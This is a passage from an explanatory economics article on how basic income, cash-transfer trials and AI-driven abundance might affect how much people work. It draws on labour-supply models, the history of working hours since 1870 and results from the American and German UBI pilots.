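People may also misjudge what a job gives them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a lonely person who chooses not to work but would be happier with a job's schedule and company, and a hard worker who believes work is essential to their happiness but would be happier at home with family. Both choices are voluntary, so inferring people's interests from their choices would miss both mistakes.

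### The tax that pays for the transfer

So far nobody has had to fund the transfer. Suppose everyone is like the person in the worked example, with w at $100,000, and the government pays each of them $12,000 from a flat tax on earnings. The tax rate has to be about 44%, and everyone works about 27 hours a week. Nobody is richer, since each person pays $12,000 in tax and gets $12,000 back. They work less only because the tax leaves them with little more than half of what they earn from an extra hour.

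Such a tax could fund a payment of at most about $12,700, at a rate of 56%. Above that rate, people cut their hours so much that revenue falls. A tax on wages therefore could not fund the $66,700 at which this person would choose to stop working.

Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, studied the same problem in a more realistic model of the American economy, where people differ in productivity, save against bad luck and may lose their jobs. In the model, adding a UBI of 10% of GDP per head, about $640 a month, to existing benefits lowers labour force participation by about 12 percentage points. Participation starts at 90% because the model leaves out students, early retirees and most spouses who stay at home. Funding the UBI raises the tax rate on an average earner by 26 percentage points. If the money came from outside the economy, participation would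 fall only about a third as much, so the taxes cause roughly two-thirds of the decline.

A small UBI can even raise labour force participation. Some benefits go only to people outside the labour force, who lose them if they take a job. When a UBI replaces part of those benefits, people keep the payment after they start work. Jaimovich and colleagues find that participation then rises for payments of up to about 4.5% of GDP per head. That is less than $300 a month, so the result has little bearing on a UBI large enough to live on.

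### Wages when many people leave at once

Korinek and Juelfs show that when unearned income rises and many people work less, labour becomes scarcer and the wage goes up. A hospital that loses nurses to a basic income, for example, has to pay the remaining ones more. In the worked example, if departures pushed w from $100,000 to $120,000, the quitting point would rise from $66,700 to $80,000. Some people who were about to leave would then stay, partly offsetting the departures.

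Jaimovich and colleagues find the opposite, a fall in wages before tax. People with a guaranteed income have less reason to save for emergencies, so the economy ends up with less capital per worker and each worker produces less. In their model, people leaving work doesn't itself raise wages, because businesses eventually cut their equipment in line with their staff. Korinek and Juelfs keep the amount of machinery fixed, which seems to better describe the first few years after a large payment starts. The model from Jaimovich and colleagues describes where the economy settles in the long run.

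AI could remove this limit on how many people stop working. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn exactly what the AI costs, so if some of them quit, the economy uses more AI and the wage does not rise. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, likewise concludes that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If software can do a bookkeeper's job for $6 an hour, employers have no reason to pay a bookkeeper $15 an hour to stay, even if many others have quit. Wages could still rise in jobs where customers insist on a human.

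### The norm of working

People also work because others expect them to. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999) assume in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* that living off one's own work is a social norm, and that people feel more pressure to follow it when more others do. In their model, each person who stops working weakens the norm and makes it a little easier for others to stop.

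Suppose 100 people would each stop working for some payment between $15,000 and $30,000, with the amounts evenly spread, if nobody disapproved. Disapproval from relatives and neighbours raises the payment each person needs by $20,000 when all the others work, and by proportionally less as people stop. The government pays everyone $32,000. Nobody quits, because even the person who needs the least now needs $35,000. Then layoffs put 70 people out of work. Disapproval now adds only $6,000, so when the jobs come back, the 73 or so people who originally needed less than $26,000 prefer to stay at home. This reduces disapproval further, and eventually the rest stop working too. The same payment can leave everyone working or nobody working, depending on what happened before.

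If AI displaces many workers, people who could still find jobs may feel less obliged to look for them, and some could choose to stop working. In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (2003), the same three economists consider work norms that adjust slowly, so that a temporary rise in unemployment can leave more people on benefits long afterwards. They also find that voters who expect the norm to weaken choose less generous benefits, which limits this process.

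Short experiments are less informative because norms change slowly. Lindbeck and Nyberg observe in *Raising Children to Work Hard* that generous benefits tend to reduce work only after a substantial delay. In their model, parents teach children to work hard partly because they know they would never refuse to support an idle son or daughter. Generous social insurance makes this teaching less necessary, and Lindbeck and Nyberg report evidence that parents do less of it. If they are right, a basic income might have its largest effect on people who grew up with it. But their evidence comes from benefits for people who are not working, whereas collecting a UBI would not mark anyone as idle.

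### What mass exit depends on

Most people, lazy or not, would choose to leave paid work if unearned income grew faster than both wages and their idea of what they need, and if most jobs offered little beyond pay. *The End of Work*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, similarly suggests that under extreme abundance, reservation wages (the lowest pay people would accept for a job) might rise so much that the labour market shrinks because people choose to work less.

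The prediction also depends on how much of a sacrifice the first hour of work is assumed to be. In the worked example, and in Korinek and Juelfs's model, it is a real sacrifice. Some economists assume it is almost no sacrifice, which guarantees that everyone works at least a little. If −3.125h² replaces the 1.5 ln(1 − h) in the example, the person works about 19 hours a week with $66,700 instead of none, and about an hour and a half with $1 million a year. Under both formulas, the person works 40 hours a week without a transfer, so current working hours cannot show which formula is right. Commuting and fixed shifts make Korinek and Juelfs's version more plausible for most jobs, while the other suits a retired carpenter who likes to take on an occasional commission.

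Free time may also become more attractive. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, argues that AI could change both the value of working and the value of its alternatives, and that discussions often confuse the two. Better games, private tutors and cheaper travel would make a free day more enjoyable. If the weight on free time in the worked example rose from 1.5 to 2, the person would quit at $50,000 instead of $66,700.

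Rising expectations have the opposite effect. The $8,000 survival cost could instead be the least a person thinks they can decently live on, which might include a car, a phone and holidays for the children. If that minimum rises as much as the transfer does, the reservation wage never rises, and no transfer is large enough to make people stop working.

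## Why did a century of rising incomes not end full-time work?

At the start of the Great Depression, Keynes (1930) argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that the slump was hiding a long rise in living standards. He predicted that people in the leading countries would be four to eight times as well off by 2030 if technology and capital kept improving. He assumed there would be no major war or large growth in population, but although both occurred, his income forecast came true.

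Keynes's case for shorter hours depends on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs, such as the desire for a better car than the one next door, only because satisfying these needs puts them above other people. Relative needs may have no limit, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer. Absolute needs can be fully met, and he expected people who reached that point to turn their energies to something other than making money.

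Keynes's fifteen-hour week was partly a proposal. He thought the habit of working was so strong that everyone would need a little work to be content, and he wanted to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, since "three hours a day is quite enough to satisfy the old Adam". He viewed the coming leisure with some dread, because he thought most rich people of his day with independent incomes and no duties had failed to make a good life of it, though he hoped others would do better with practice.

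### Income and hours since 1870

Swiss income per person is now about six times its 1930 level, according to Avenir Suisse, a think tank. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that by 2008, American, French and German incomes were about five times their 1930 level, and British income a little over four times. In principle, someone content with the average income of 1930 could now earn it by working about one day a week.

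Few people do this. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, put together these figures for yearly hours per worker:

| | 1870 | 1929 | 1950 | 2000 | Change, 1929–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,878 | −19% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,463 | −31% |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,443 | −34% |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,653 | −27% |

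A fifteen-hour week for 46 weeks a year comes to 690 hours, about 70% below the 1929 figures. More recently, workers in rich countries worked between 1,300 and 1,800 hours a year, according to Our World in Data (2024). Germany is near the bottom of that range, at 1,354 hours in a count republished by the World Economic Forum (2021), and the United States is near the top.

Much of the fall in the working week came before the forecast. Between 1913 and 1929, the full-time week fell from 57 hours to 46 in Germany and from 62 to 48 in France, so people may have expected it to keep getting much shorter. In 2000, men in full-time jobs still worked about 43 hours a week in the United States, 42 in Britain, 41 in Germany and 37 in France. Women in full-time jobs worked two to six hours less.

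Since then, the reduction has come increasingly from days off and part-time jobs. German workers had 13 days of holiday in 1870 and about 42 in 2000, while Americans went from 4 to 20. Huberman and Minns attribute almost half of the present gap in yearly hours between the two countries to this difference in holidays. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2026) notes that the older figures cover only full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job. The fall since 1929 therefore partly reflects the spread of part-time jobs.

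Americans now start work later and spend longer in retirement, but their careers may be no shorter than in the late nineteenth century. Those who started work in 1880 could expect to spend 40.1 years in the labour force, and those who started in 1995 could expect 40.3, according to an estimate by the economic historian Robert Fogel that Huberman and Minns cite. Many people in the earlier group died before they could retire. Most of the extra years of schooling and retirement have come from longer lives.

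Men's paid hours have also fallen, but women's move into paid jobs offsets much of that drop in the totals. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, find that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, average about 30 hours of paid work a week, roughly the same as in 1900. Men's hours fell and women's rose by a similar amount, as in many other countries. These figures leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, so a woman who gave up ten hours of housework for ten hours in an office counts as working more.

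### New wants, better jobs and unequal gains

One explanation is that people found new things to want. Huberman and Minns contrast American unions, which stopped pressing for shorter hours after the Second World War as their members rushed to buy consumer goods, with European unions, which kept campaigning for a shorter week. Status competition also keeps hours long. If every family wants a house in the best school district and all of them double their earnings, the same number still miss out, and no family can cut its hours without hurting its chances of getting a house there.

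Most of the evidence for status competition comes from studies of inequality, since a wider gap gives people more to catch up with. In workplace records from 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns find that wider pay gaps went with longer hours. Economists have found a similar pattern in recent American and German data, but some of them attribute it to ambition, because an extra hour at the office may win a much bigger promotion where pay is very unequal. Data on hours and wages can't be used to tell whether a lawyer who works until nine is trying to keep up with the neighbours or to make partner.

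Work has also become more pleasant. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, reports that only 3% of American jobs were disagreeable by 2009, under the economic historian Robert Gordon's classification. It adds that when NPR's *Planet Money* looked into the fifteen-hour forecast in 2015, the people it found working 50 to 100 hours a week included a psychotherapist and a professor, though a few enthusiasts are weak evidence about everyone else. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) estimates that the best working week for Germany is 37 hours, still far more than fifteen, and that graduates, white-collar staff and high earners would gain the most from a cap at that level. Those are the people most likely to have interesting jobs, and they would still like to work somewhat less.

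A third explanation is that most people did not get their share of the growth. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, likewise regards widening income inequality as the main thing the forecast missed. This explanation fits the United States, where typical wages have grown slowly since the late 1970s, but it does not explain why well-paid Americans, who did get richer, did not cut their hours.

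### Taxes, laws and unions

The economist Edward Prescott observed in 2004 that Americans worked 50% more than Germans, French and Italians, though not in the early 1970s, and he attributed the gap to Europe's higher taxes. People in heavily taxed countries do work less, but *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025) finds that the link disappears once the study accounts for working-time rules and the share of workers with formal contracts. Limits on weekly hours, overtime rules and paid leave seem to matter more than the tax on an extra hour.

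Political power helps explain who got those rules. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws cutting the working week. Huberman and Minns find that hours in Europe before 1913 fell further where more men could vote. In the United States, state governments made the rules, and a steady flow of immigrants willing to work long days weakened the demand for shorter ones. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, observe that most of the worldwide reduction in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were growing.

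A law that shortens everyone's working week can also give people shorter hours they could not get on their own. An accountant who would happily take a fifth less pay for a four-day week may find no employer who offers one, and a junior colleague who asks for it may look uncommitted.

Researchers disagree about whether rules on working hours cause hours to fall or only put into effect what richer people want anyway. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell, two economists in Stockholm, take the second view, because hours have fallen at a similar pace in countries with very different politics. Andreescu and colleagues reply that free time came only after collective campaigns, and they call the link between productivity and hours "political". Both views can be partly right. Rising productivity makes a shorter week possible, and differences in hours between equally rich countries suggest that politics determines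 how much shorter it becomes.

### A ten-times-richer world

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, conclude that the 1930 forecast had the direction right and the size badly wrong. In 25 countries, yearly hours per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year between 1870 and 1998. Their explanation is that when wages rise, the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect, however rich people already are. If productivity and wages rise by a factor P, then:

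new hours = old hours × P^(−ν)

The number ν measures how much stronger the income effect of a wage rise is than the substitution effect. Economists commonly assume that ν is zero, in which case hours don't change as wages rise. One set of estimates from American households implies that ν is 0.184. At that value, a person working 40 hours a week whose wage doubles cuts back to about 35 hours and earns 76% more.

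The formula comes from a utility function in which an hour of work becomes harder to bear as consumption grows. Boppart and Krusell replace hours, h, with h × c^(ν/(1−ν)), where c is consumption. If ν is 0.184, someone who consumes ten times as much as today finds 24 hours of work as burdensome as 40 hours now. They prove that only utility functions of this general form let hours fall at a constant rate while the economy grows at a constant rate.

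If productivity rises tenfold, the formula gives a week of about 26 hours and an income 6.5 times as high. For income to rise tenfold, productivity has to rise about 17-fold, and the week falls to about 24 hours. Andreescu and colleagues find that hours fall slightly less, by 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity, which gives 28 hours after a tenfold rise. For the week to fall to 15 hours, with ν at 0.184, productivity would have to rise about 200-fold. At 2% growth a year, the tenfold rise takes 116 years and the 200-fold rise about 270. Even if AI made growth several times faster, the formula implies that most people would still have a substantial part-time job in a very rich world.

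The main rival theory fits much of the same history but predicts almost no further fall in working hours. It assumes that people need a minimum level of consumption, like the survival cost in the earlier worked example. Hours therefore fall as wages rise from a low level but hardly change once income is far above that minimum. If this theory is right, people in a world ten times richer would still work roughly as many hours a week as they do today.

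Hours per person in the United States have shown no lasting fall since 1950, which seems to favour the rival explanation. In a column for VoxEU, where economists summarise their research, Boppart and Krusell treat the country as an exception and point to the tax cuts of the 1980s, women's entry into jobs, stagnant wages for most workers and the baby boom. More recent data are harder for them to explain. *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* (Birinci, Karabarbounis and See, 2026) shows that hours per person in other rich countries have risen since about 2000. Most of the rise comes from more people having jobs, so it doesn't refute a theory about the length of the working week, but it makes a steady decline less certain.

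Average hours can fall because people work shorter weeks or because fewer people work. Boppart and Krusell find that almost all of the long-run fall came from shorter hours per worker, with no clear trend in participation. In *Labor Supply in the Future*, Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017) expect that a shrinking share of the population will work instead, because commuting and fixed schedules make very short jobs impractical. If every job stayed at 40 hours, the fall to an average of 26 would mean that about a third of workers had stopped working.

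### If wages fall while other income rises

All these estimates come from a period when people got richer mainly because an hour of work paid more. Unearned income doesn't raise the reward for an extra hour of work, so the same gain in income would reduce hours by more.

Dividends or a basic income can reduce working hours much more than higher wages do. The person in the earlier worked example earns $40,000 for a 40-hour week. If their wage doubles, they still work 40 hours. If they instead receive $40,000 a year in dividends or basic income, they cut their week to 16 hours, close to the 1930 forecast. If their wage also halves, they stop working. This person responds unusually strongly, so the example exaggerates the effect, but a century of rising wages probably still understates how far hours would fall if people had income without working. Boppart and Krusell's formula can't predict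 that fall because it describes an economy in which wages and other income grow together. Applied to a halved wage with no other income, it gives a longer week of about 45 hours.

Retirement is the closest large-scale precedent for living on a secure income without a job. As countries set up public pensions, older people's working hours fell sharply, and Gethin and Saez find that national income no longer predicts those hours once they account for pension coverage. Many people therefore do leave work for good when they have a secure income without it. But a 35-year-old with a basic income would be in a different position. Retired people are older and often in worse health, some pension schemes reduce payments to those who keep working, and not having a job at 70 is socially accepted.

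Health benefits also appear to have reduced work among younger American adults. Birinci and colleagues attribute most of the fall in hours worked per person in the US since 2000 to benefits for people without jobs, above all Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Medicaid enrollment grew from about 20 million in the early 1970s to almost 100 million in the early 2020s. But people can lose Medicaid if they earn too much, so part of this effect would not occur under a UBI.

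Figures on hours also do not show whether people wanted the time off. American workers averaged 1,756 hours in 1938, fewer than in 2000, because employers had too little work and the government urged them to share it among workers. French workers averaged nearly the same that year, 1,760 hours, after a law shortened the working week. But many of the Americans would have preferred longer hours and the extra pay.

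## What happens to work when people are given regular cash?

In a cash trial, researchers give regular payments to randomly chosen applicants and compare them with applicants who receive little or nothing. Both groups face the same wages, taxes and employers, so a clear difference in how much they work comes from the money. This difference is the income effect, and people who leave work during a trial mostly do so by choice.

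### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch recruited people around Dallas and Chicago, mainly through letters offering "$50 or more" a month. Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, with a household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. All 3,000 people who enrolled received $50 a month at first. OpenResearch then randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. The small payment gave the comparison group a reason to keep in touch, and 96% of participants still answered the main survey two and a half years later. The average household had three members and an income of about $29,900 before the trial, so $1,000 a month raised its income by about 40%.

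The January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share of people with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower among recipients than in the comparison group, where it was 63%. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less on average and earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payment. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar paid, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, including about 16 cents from the recipient. The household's marginal propensity to earn was about minus 0.28, less than half the size of the minus 0.6 for the person in the earlier worked example.

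The first version of the paper, from July 2024, estimated that participation fell by 2 points, and a later version estimated 3.9. The estimate depends heavily on the data used. Surveys alone give 2.3 points, state payroll records alone give 6.6, and the 4.1-point estimate combines the two. Payroll records miss some freelance and gig work, so recipients who moved into it would wrongly appear jobless, but Vivalt and colleagues find no sign of this shift. They call the result a fall in labour market participation, although it measures the share of people with a job. Labour force participation includes job seekers, and it may have fallen by less because recipients were more likely than the comparison group to be looking for work.

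Most of the reduction in work came from fewer people having jobs, not from people working shorter weeks. This fits the theory for workers who cannot choose their hours, and 44% of participants with jobs at the start wanted to work more or less than they did. But few recipients seem to have left work for good. The average spell without a job lasted about 8.6 months among recipients and 7.8 months in the comparison group, so much of the effect was longer gaps between jobs.

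The gap in employment widened during the second and third years, which is consistent with recipients slowly losing touch with the labour market. It then narrowed as the last payment approached and recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

#### What recipients did with the time

Whole-day diaries that participants kept on a phone app show that the time freed from work went mainly to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in the time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. They also found no improvement across 35 aspects of job quality, from benefits to the behaviour of managers, although supporters of cash payments had hoped that recipients would use the money to hold out for better jobs. Recipients with jobs earned 13 cents an hour less than the comparison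 group, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but they were not significantly more likely to start one. Those in their twenties may have studied more, though the difference could be chance. This younger group cut back on work more than recipients in their thirties, whose work changed very little. Before the results came out, a group of American economists predicted the effect on work fairly accurately, but they expected higher wages and more education than the trial produced.

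Recipients' life satisfaction and mood improved in the first year. The gains had shrunk by the second, and by the end recipients scored slightly below the comparison group, though not significantly. Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money. The first year also fell in the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have brought unusual relief. In either case, a one-year trial would have overstated the lasting benefit.

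### €1,200 a month in Germany

The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") funded a German trial with private donations. More than two million people applied. Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, live alone, have a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and not be long-term unemployed. The researchers sorted suitable applicants into groups of 32 people with similar finances, health and political views, and drew two from almost every group to receive €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from mid-2021. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that 122 people received the money, but the main analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 others.

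The payment raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%. The payment alone was close to the German poverty line for a single person, so a recipient who wanted to quit work could have lived on it, meagrely, for three years.

Hardly any recipients stopped working. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, used social security records and found that the change in the share of people with a job differed by only 0.3 percentage points between recipients and the comparison group. Some recipients moved from full-time to part-time work, and recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, but neither difference is statistically significant. Recipients changed jobs no more often than the comparison group and sent about a third fewer job applications. The share in education or training was about three percentage points higher among recipients, but this could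 also be due to chance.

In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), recipients' scores on an index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 65% of it. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was still 0.36 standard deviations.

Recipients saved about €450 a month more than the comparison group, gave 7–8% of the money to charity, friends and relatives, and travelled more. They spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and probably slept longer. Their satisfaction with their income faded while the payments continued, and their satisfaction with work rose in the second half of the trial. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the money let people change their habits, and that they kept the new habits after the payments ended.

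These results are self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure stress from cortisol in hair, but too few participants provided usable samples. About half of the participants supported a UBI, and people who missed out on €43,200 may have felt worse as a result, though the researchers checked for this and think it an unlikely explanation. The gain in sense of purpose, 0.25 standard deviations, is the least certain, and it weakens when the analysis compares final scores instead of changes since the start. More importantly, recipients kept their jobs, so the trial shows that employed people feel better with a secure second income but not how they would feel without work.

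### How far the two trials disagree

The German and American trials' results on work are compatible, though newspaper accounts can make them seem contradictory. Average weekly hours fell by about 1.3 in both. With only 107 recipients, the German trial was too small to rule out a five-percentage-point fall in employment, which is larger than the American estimate.

The German and American effects on earnings are also closer once savings are taken into account. German employers' spending on recipients' pay and social insurance fell by about €145 a month relative to the comparison group, or 12 cents for each euro recipients were given. Recipients saved about a third of the money, so the fall was about 19 cents for each euro they spent. American recipients, who saved almost nothing, earned 16 cents less per dollar. The German figure is imprecise, and the two measures of earnings differ slightly,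 but these results are not evidence that Germans are much more attached to work than Americans.

Some real differences probably remain, many of them because the studies sampled different people. At the start, 94% of the German recipients were working, compared with 58% of the Americans. Someone with a steady job has to quit to become jobless, while an American between short-lived jobs only has to wait a little longer before taking the next one. More than half of the Americans also lived with children, and a parent may value an extra free hour more than a single person does.

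Welfare rules affected who could take part in the trials and how they responded. The German trial excluded long-term unemployed people because welfare rules would have cut their benefits by up to the full €1,200. The American trial excluded people on disability benefits or in public housing for a similar reason, and Illinois passed a law to protect participants' other benefits. A national UBI would reach the excluded groups, but neither trial shows how they would respond.

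The difference in wellbeing between the trials is much too large to be chance. The American trial rules out an improvement in mental health of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, while the German one found 0.31. Bohmann and colleagues offer three reasons. The American payment supported a household of three on average, so each person had less money to spend as they liked. Germany's health insurance and safety net already covered basic needs, so recipients could spend the money on friends, travel and rest. Some Americans also gave up jobs that had provided company and structure.

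The last reason cannot account for much. Only about 4% of the recipients were out of work because of the payment, so to cancel an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations in mental health, each of them would have had to lose more than seven, a larger drop than anyone experiences. Household size is a more plausible explanation, and comparing Americans who lived alone with those who had families would be a good way to test it.

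### Thirty American pilots

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots chose recipients at random and published the effect on employment. In those 30, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver.

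Most of that spread is probably noise. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer. With 151 recipients, 175 people in the comparison group and about half of each group in work, chance would produce an employment gap of more than 11 percentage points in one pilot out of 20, even if the money had no effect. Small pilots are therefore a weak basis for the 2025 announcement by the campaign group Mayors for a Guaranteed Income that twenty studies showed increased employment.

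The pilots also lost track of 37% of their participants on average. Suppose 150 people receive cash, 150 do not, and 75 in each group have a job. If every recipient answers the final survey, but a third of the working people in the other group are too busy to reply, the survey will show 50% of recipients in work and only 40% of the others. The payment will seem to have raised employment when it had no effect on it. Some pilots also counted unpaid care at home as employment.

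In the four pilots with more than 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It fell by about 5 points in Compton, California, 4 in Los Angeles and 4.1 in the OpenResearch trial, and rose by 0.2 in Chelsea, Massachusetts. Corinth and Mayhew express the result as an income elasticity of minus 0.18, which means that a 10% rise in income lowers the share of people in work by about 1.8%. Other studies of how extra income affects work show similar or slightly weaker responses.

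Large pilots aren't always reliable, however. The largest, in Los Angeles, had 3,202 recipients but lost 55% of its sample. Weighting each of the 30 pilots by its number of recipients gives an average fall of about 0.4 points, so the overall result is close to zero with or without weighting. The OpenResearch trial is the most reliable, because nearly all of its participants stayed in the study and their answers could be checked against payroll records. It suggests that $1,000 a month slightly reduces work among people on low incomes.

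### Older trials and permanent payments

Other programmes have lasted longer, reached whole populations or paid people in very different economies.

| Programme | Payment | What happened to work |
|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax trials, late 1960s to early 1980s | Cash for poor families, which shrank as they earned more | Husbands worked about two weeks a year less, and wives and single mothers about three. |
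| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, who kept it if they found a job | Employment changed little. |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About 75 US cents a day to every adult in the selected villages, for up to 12 years | In the first years, people worked about as much as before, but moved from wage jobs into their own small businesses. |
| Iran, from late 2010 | A monthly payment to almost everyone, at first worth over a quarter of a typical household's income | Most people worked as much as before, though some in their twenties may have worked less. |
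| Alaska's dividend | A yearly share of the returns on the state's oil fund, $1,606 in 2019 | The share of people with a job did not change, but part-time work rose by 1.8 points. |
| Eastern Cherokee casino payments, North Carolina | A share of casino profits to every member of the tribe | Parents were as likely to work as before. |

The negative income tax trials probably exaggerate the effect of a UBI on work. Each extra dollar that a family earned reduced its payment, so the trials discouraged work through the substitution effect as well as the income effect. The Finnish trial had the opposite bias. Unemployed Finns normally lose benefits when they take a job, and the trial removed that penalty. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) links the Finnish result to the removal of such penalties, not to a large income effect.

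Kenya's experiment has the most ambitious design, because entire villages receive the money, some for 12 years. But its recipients were very poor. A farm labourer could use a little cash to stock a market stall and earn more working for themselves, while an office worker in Dallas rarely needs $1,000 a month to be able to work. In Iran, the payment compensated people for the removal of fuel subsidies, which raised their living costs at the same time. Inflation later eroded much of the payment's value, so the programme can't clearly show how people would respond to a large permanent income.

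Alaska's dividend is closest to a UBI in form because it is permanent, nearly universal and paid in a rich economy. But the 2019 payment would cover only about five weeks at the poverty guideline of $16,000 a year, so it is too small to let anyone stop working. The economists Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found a modest reduction in work, unlike the study behind the table, so even the small effect is disputed. The payments to the Eastern Cherokee are also permanent, but they vary with the casino's profits.

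None of these programmes has given people in a rich country a permanent income large enough to live on. The longest of the 30 American pilots, Baby's First Years, paid low-income mothers $333 a month for more than six years. It found no significant effect on whether they worked, but few of them could have given up a job for $4,000 a year.

### What a pilot cannot show

A temporary payment could have a smaller or larger effect than a permanent one. The American recipients spent most of the money as it came or used it to replace lost earnings. If they had spread it over the rest of their lives, as economic theory commonly assumes people do with a windfall, Vivalt and colleagues calculate that they would have saved about 90% of it and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. They would then have had little reason to work less. Because they instead treated the payment much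 like ordinary income, their response in those three years may resemble the early response to a permanent $1,000 a month.

Few people give up a career for a three-year payment. A permanent payment might persuade more of them to do so, and could also affect what people study, when they retire and whether they look for a demanding job. The effects would take decades to show up. Most of these choices would probably reduce paid work, though a guaranteed income might lead some people to train for longer and earn more.

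The size of the payment matters as much as its duration. Doubling a payment may lead far more than twice as many people to quit. In the earlier worked example, a person offered only full-time work did not quit until the transfer reached 87% of their pay, so data from a $12,000 payment would not show what they would do at $35,000. The German trial came closer to testing a living income, and its results suggest that few young people in steady jobs would quit for a life near the poverty line, but they don't show what those people would do with an average wage.

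Pilots are also too small to change the wider economy or social norms. The 107 recipients in Germany, a country of more than 80 million people, could not affect the wages employers paid or the rents landlords charged. If millions of people received the money, wages and rents could change, and the norm of working could weaken as Lindbeck and his colleagues describe. Or the payment might make it more respectable to take time off to care for a sick parent, which would reduce paid work without anyone becoming idle.

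Donors funded both of the main trials, so recipients gained money without facing a higher tax on their wages. Governments lost about 4 cents in tax revenue for each dollar paid in the American trial, and about 7.5 cents per euro in the German one, because recipients worked less, according to the researchers. These figures leave out the much larger cost of the payments themselves and the effect of the taxes that would fund them. In Jaimovich and colleagues' model, those taxes cause about two-thirds of the fall in participation. Without them, participation falls by about 4 percentage points, which is close to what OpenResearch found. If the model is roughly right, a pilot misses most of the fall in work that a tax-funded UBI would cause.

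Recipients also weren't living in the economy that post-work forecasts describe. Corinth and Mayhew point out that the American pilots ran during or soon after the pandemic, amid large emergency payments and then high inflation, and that their results may not carry over to a labour market transformed by AI. A pilot recipient who leaves a warehouse job can usually find another job later. If robots had taken most warehouse jobs, someone who wanted only a few months off might be unable to return.

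### A permanent UBI funded by taxes

No trial can run for several generations, so economists use models to study what a basic income might do over that time. In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (2024), Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández model an American economy in which people choose how much to work, save and study, and parents decide how much to invest in their young children's skills. In their model, the government pays everyone a basic income and raises taxes to fund it. They then trace the effects across generations.

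Many adults alive when the payments begin gain from them, especially older workers without a degree. They have already made their choices about education, receive the money for the rest of their lives, and pay the higher taxes for relatively few working years. People born later do worse. Higher taxes reduce the reward for having skills, so parents invest less in their children and fewer people get a degree. People also save less, which leaves businesses with less capital. As earnings fall, the government has to raise tax rates again to keep making the same payment. In the long run, the typical newborn would be better off in an economy without the UBI.

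A three-year trial would miss nearly all of this loss, which falls mainly on people who are not yet born, even if it improved the lives of the people it paid, as the German trial did. The loss is still a prediction, and it depends on how strongly parents respond to taxes that their children will pay decades later, which is hard to measure. A payment might also help poor parents invest more in their children, but in the model the damage from higher taxes outweighs this benefit.

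In an earlier version of the paper, Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk that people will be unable to work. They conclude that a UBI could then be useful as a temporary measure for workers whose skills have gone out of date, but not as a permanent policy. They assume that human skills will keep earning a good wage. If AI did most skilled work, a child who learned less would lose much less future pay, and the government could tax the owners of machines instead of workers. The main long-run harm in the model would then shrink, though learning might still matter for reasons other than pay.

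## What happens to work when people become rich?

Payments in a basic income pilot stop after a few years, but a large lottery prize can support its winner for life. Someone who wins $1 million after tax and invests it at 4% gets $40,000 a year without working, much like a citizen of a society that lives on capital income. Lottery winners are therefore better evidence than pilot recipients of how people respond to lasting wealth.

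### Why economists study lottery winners

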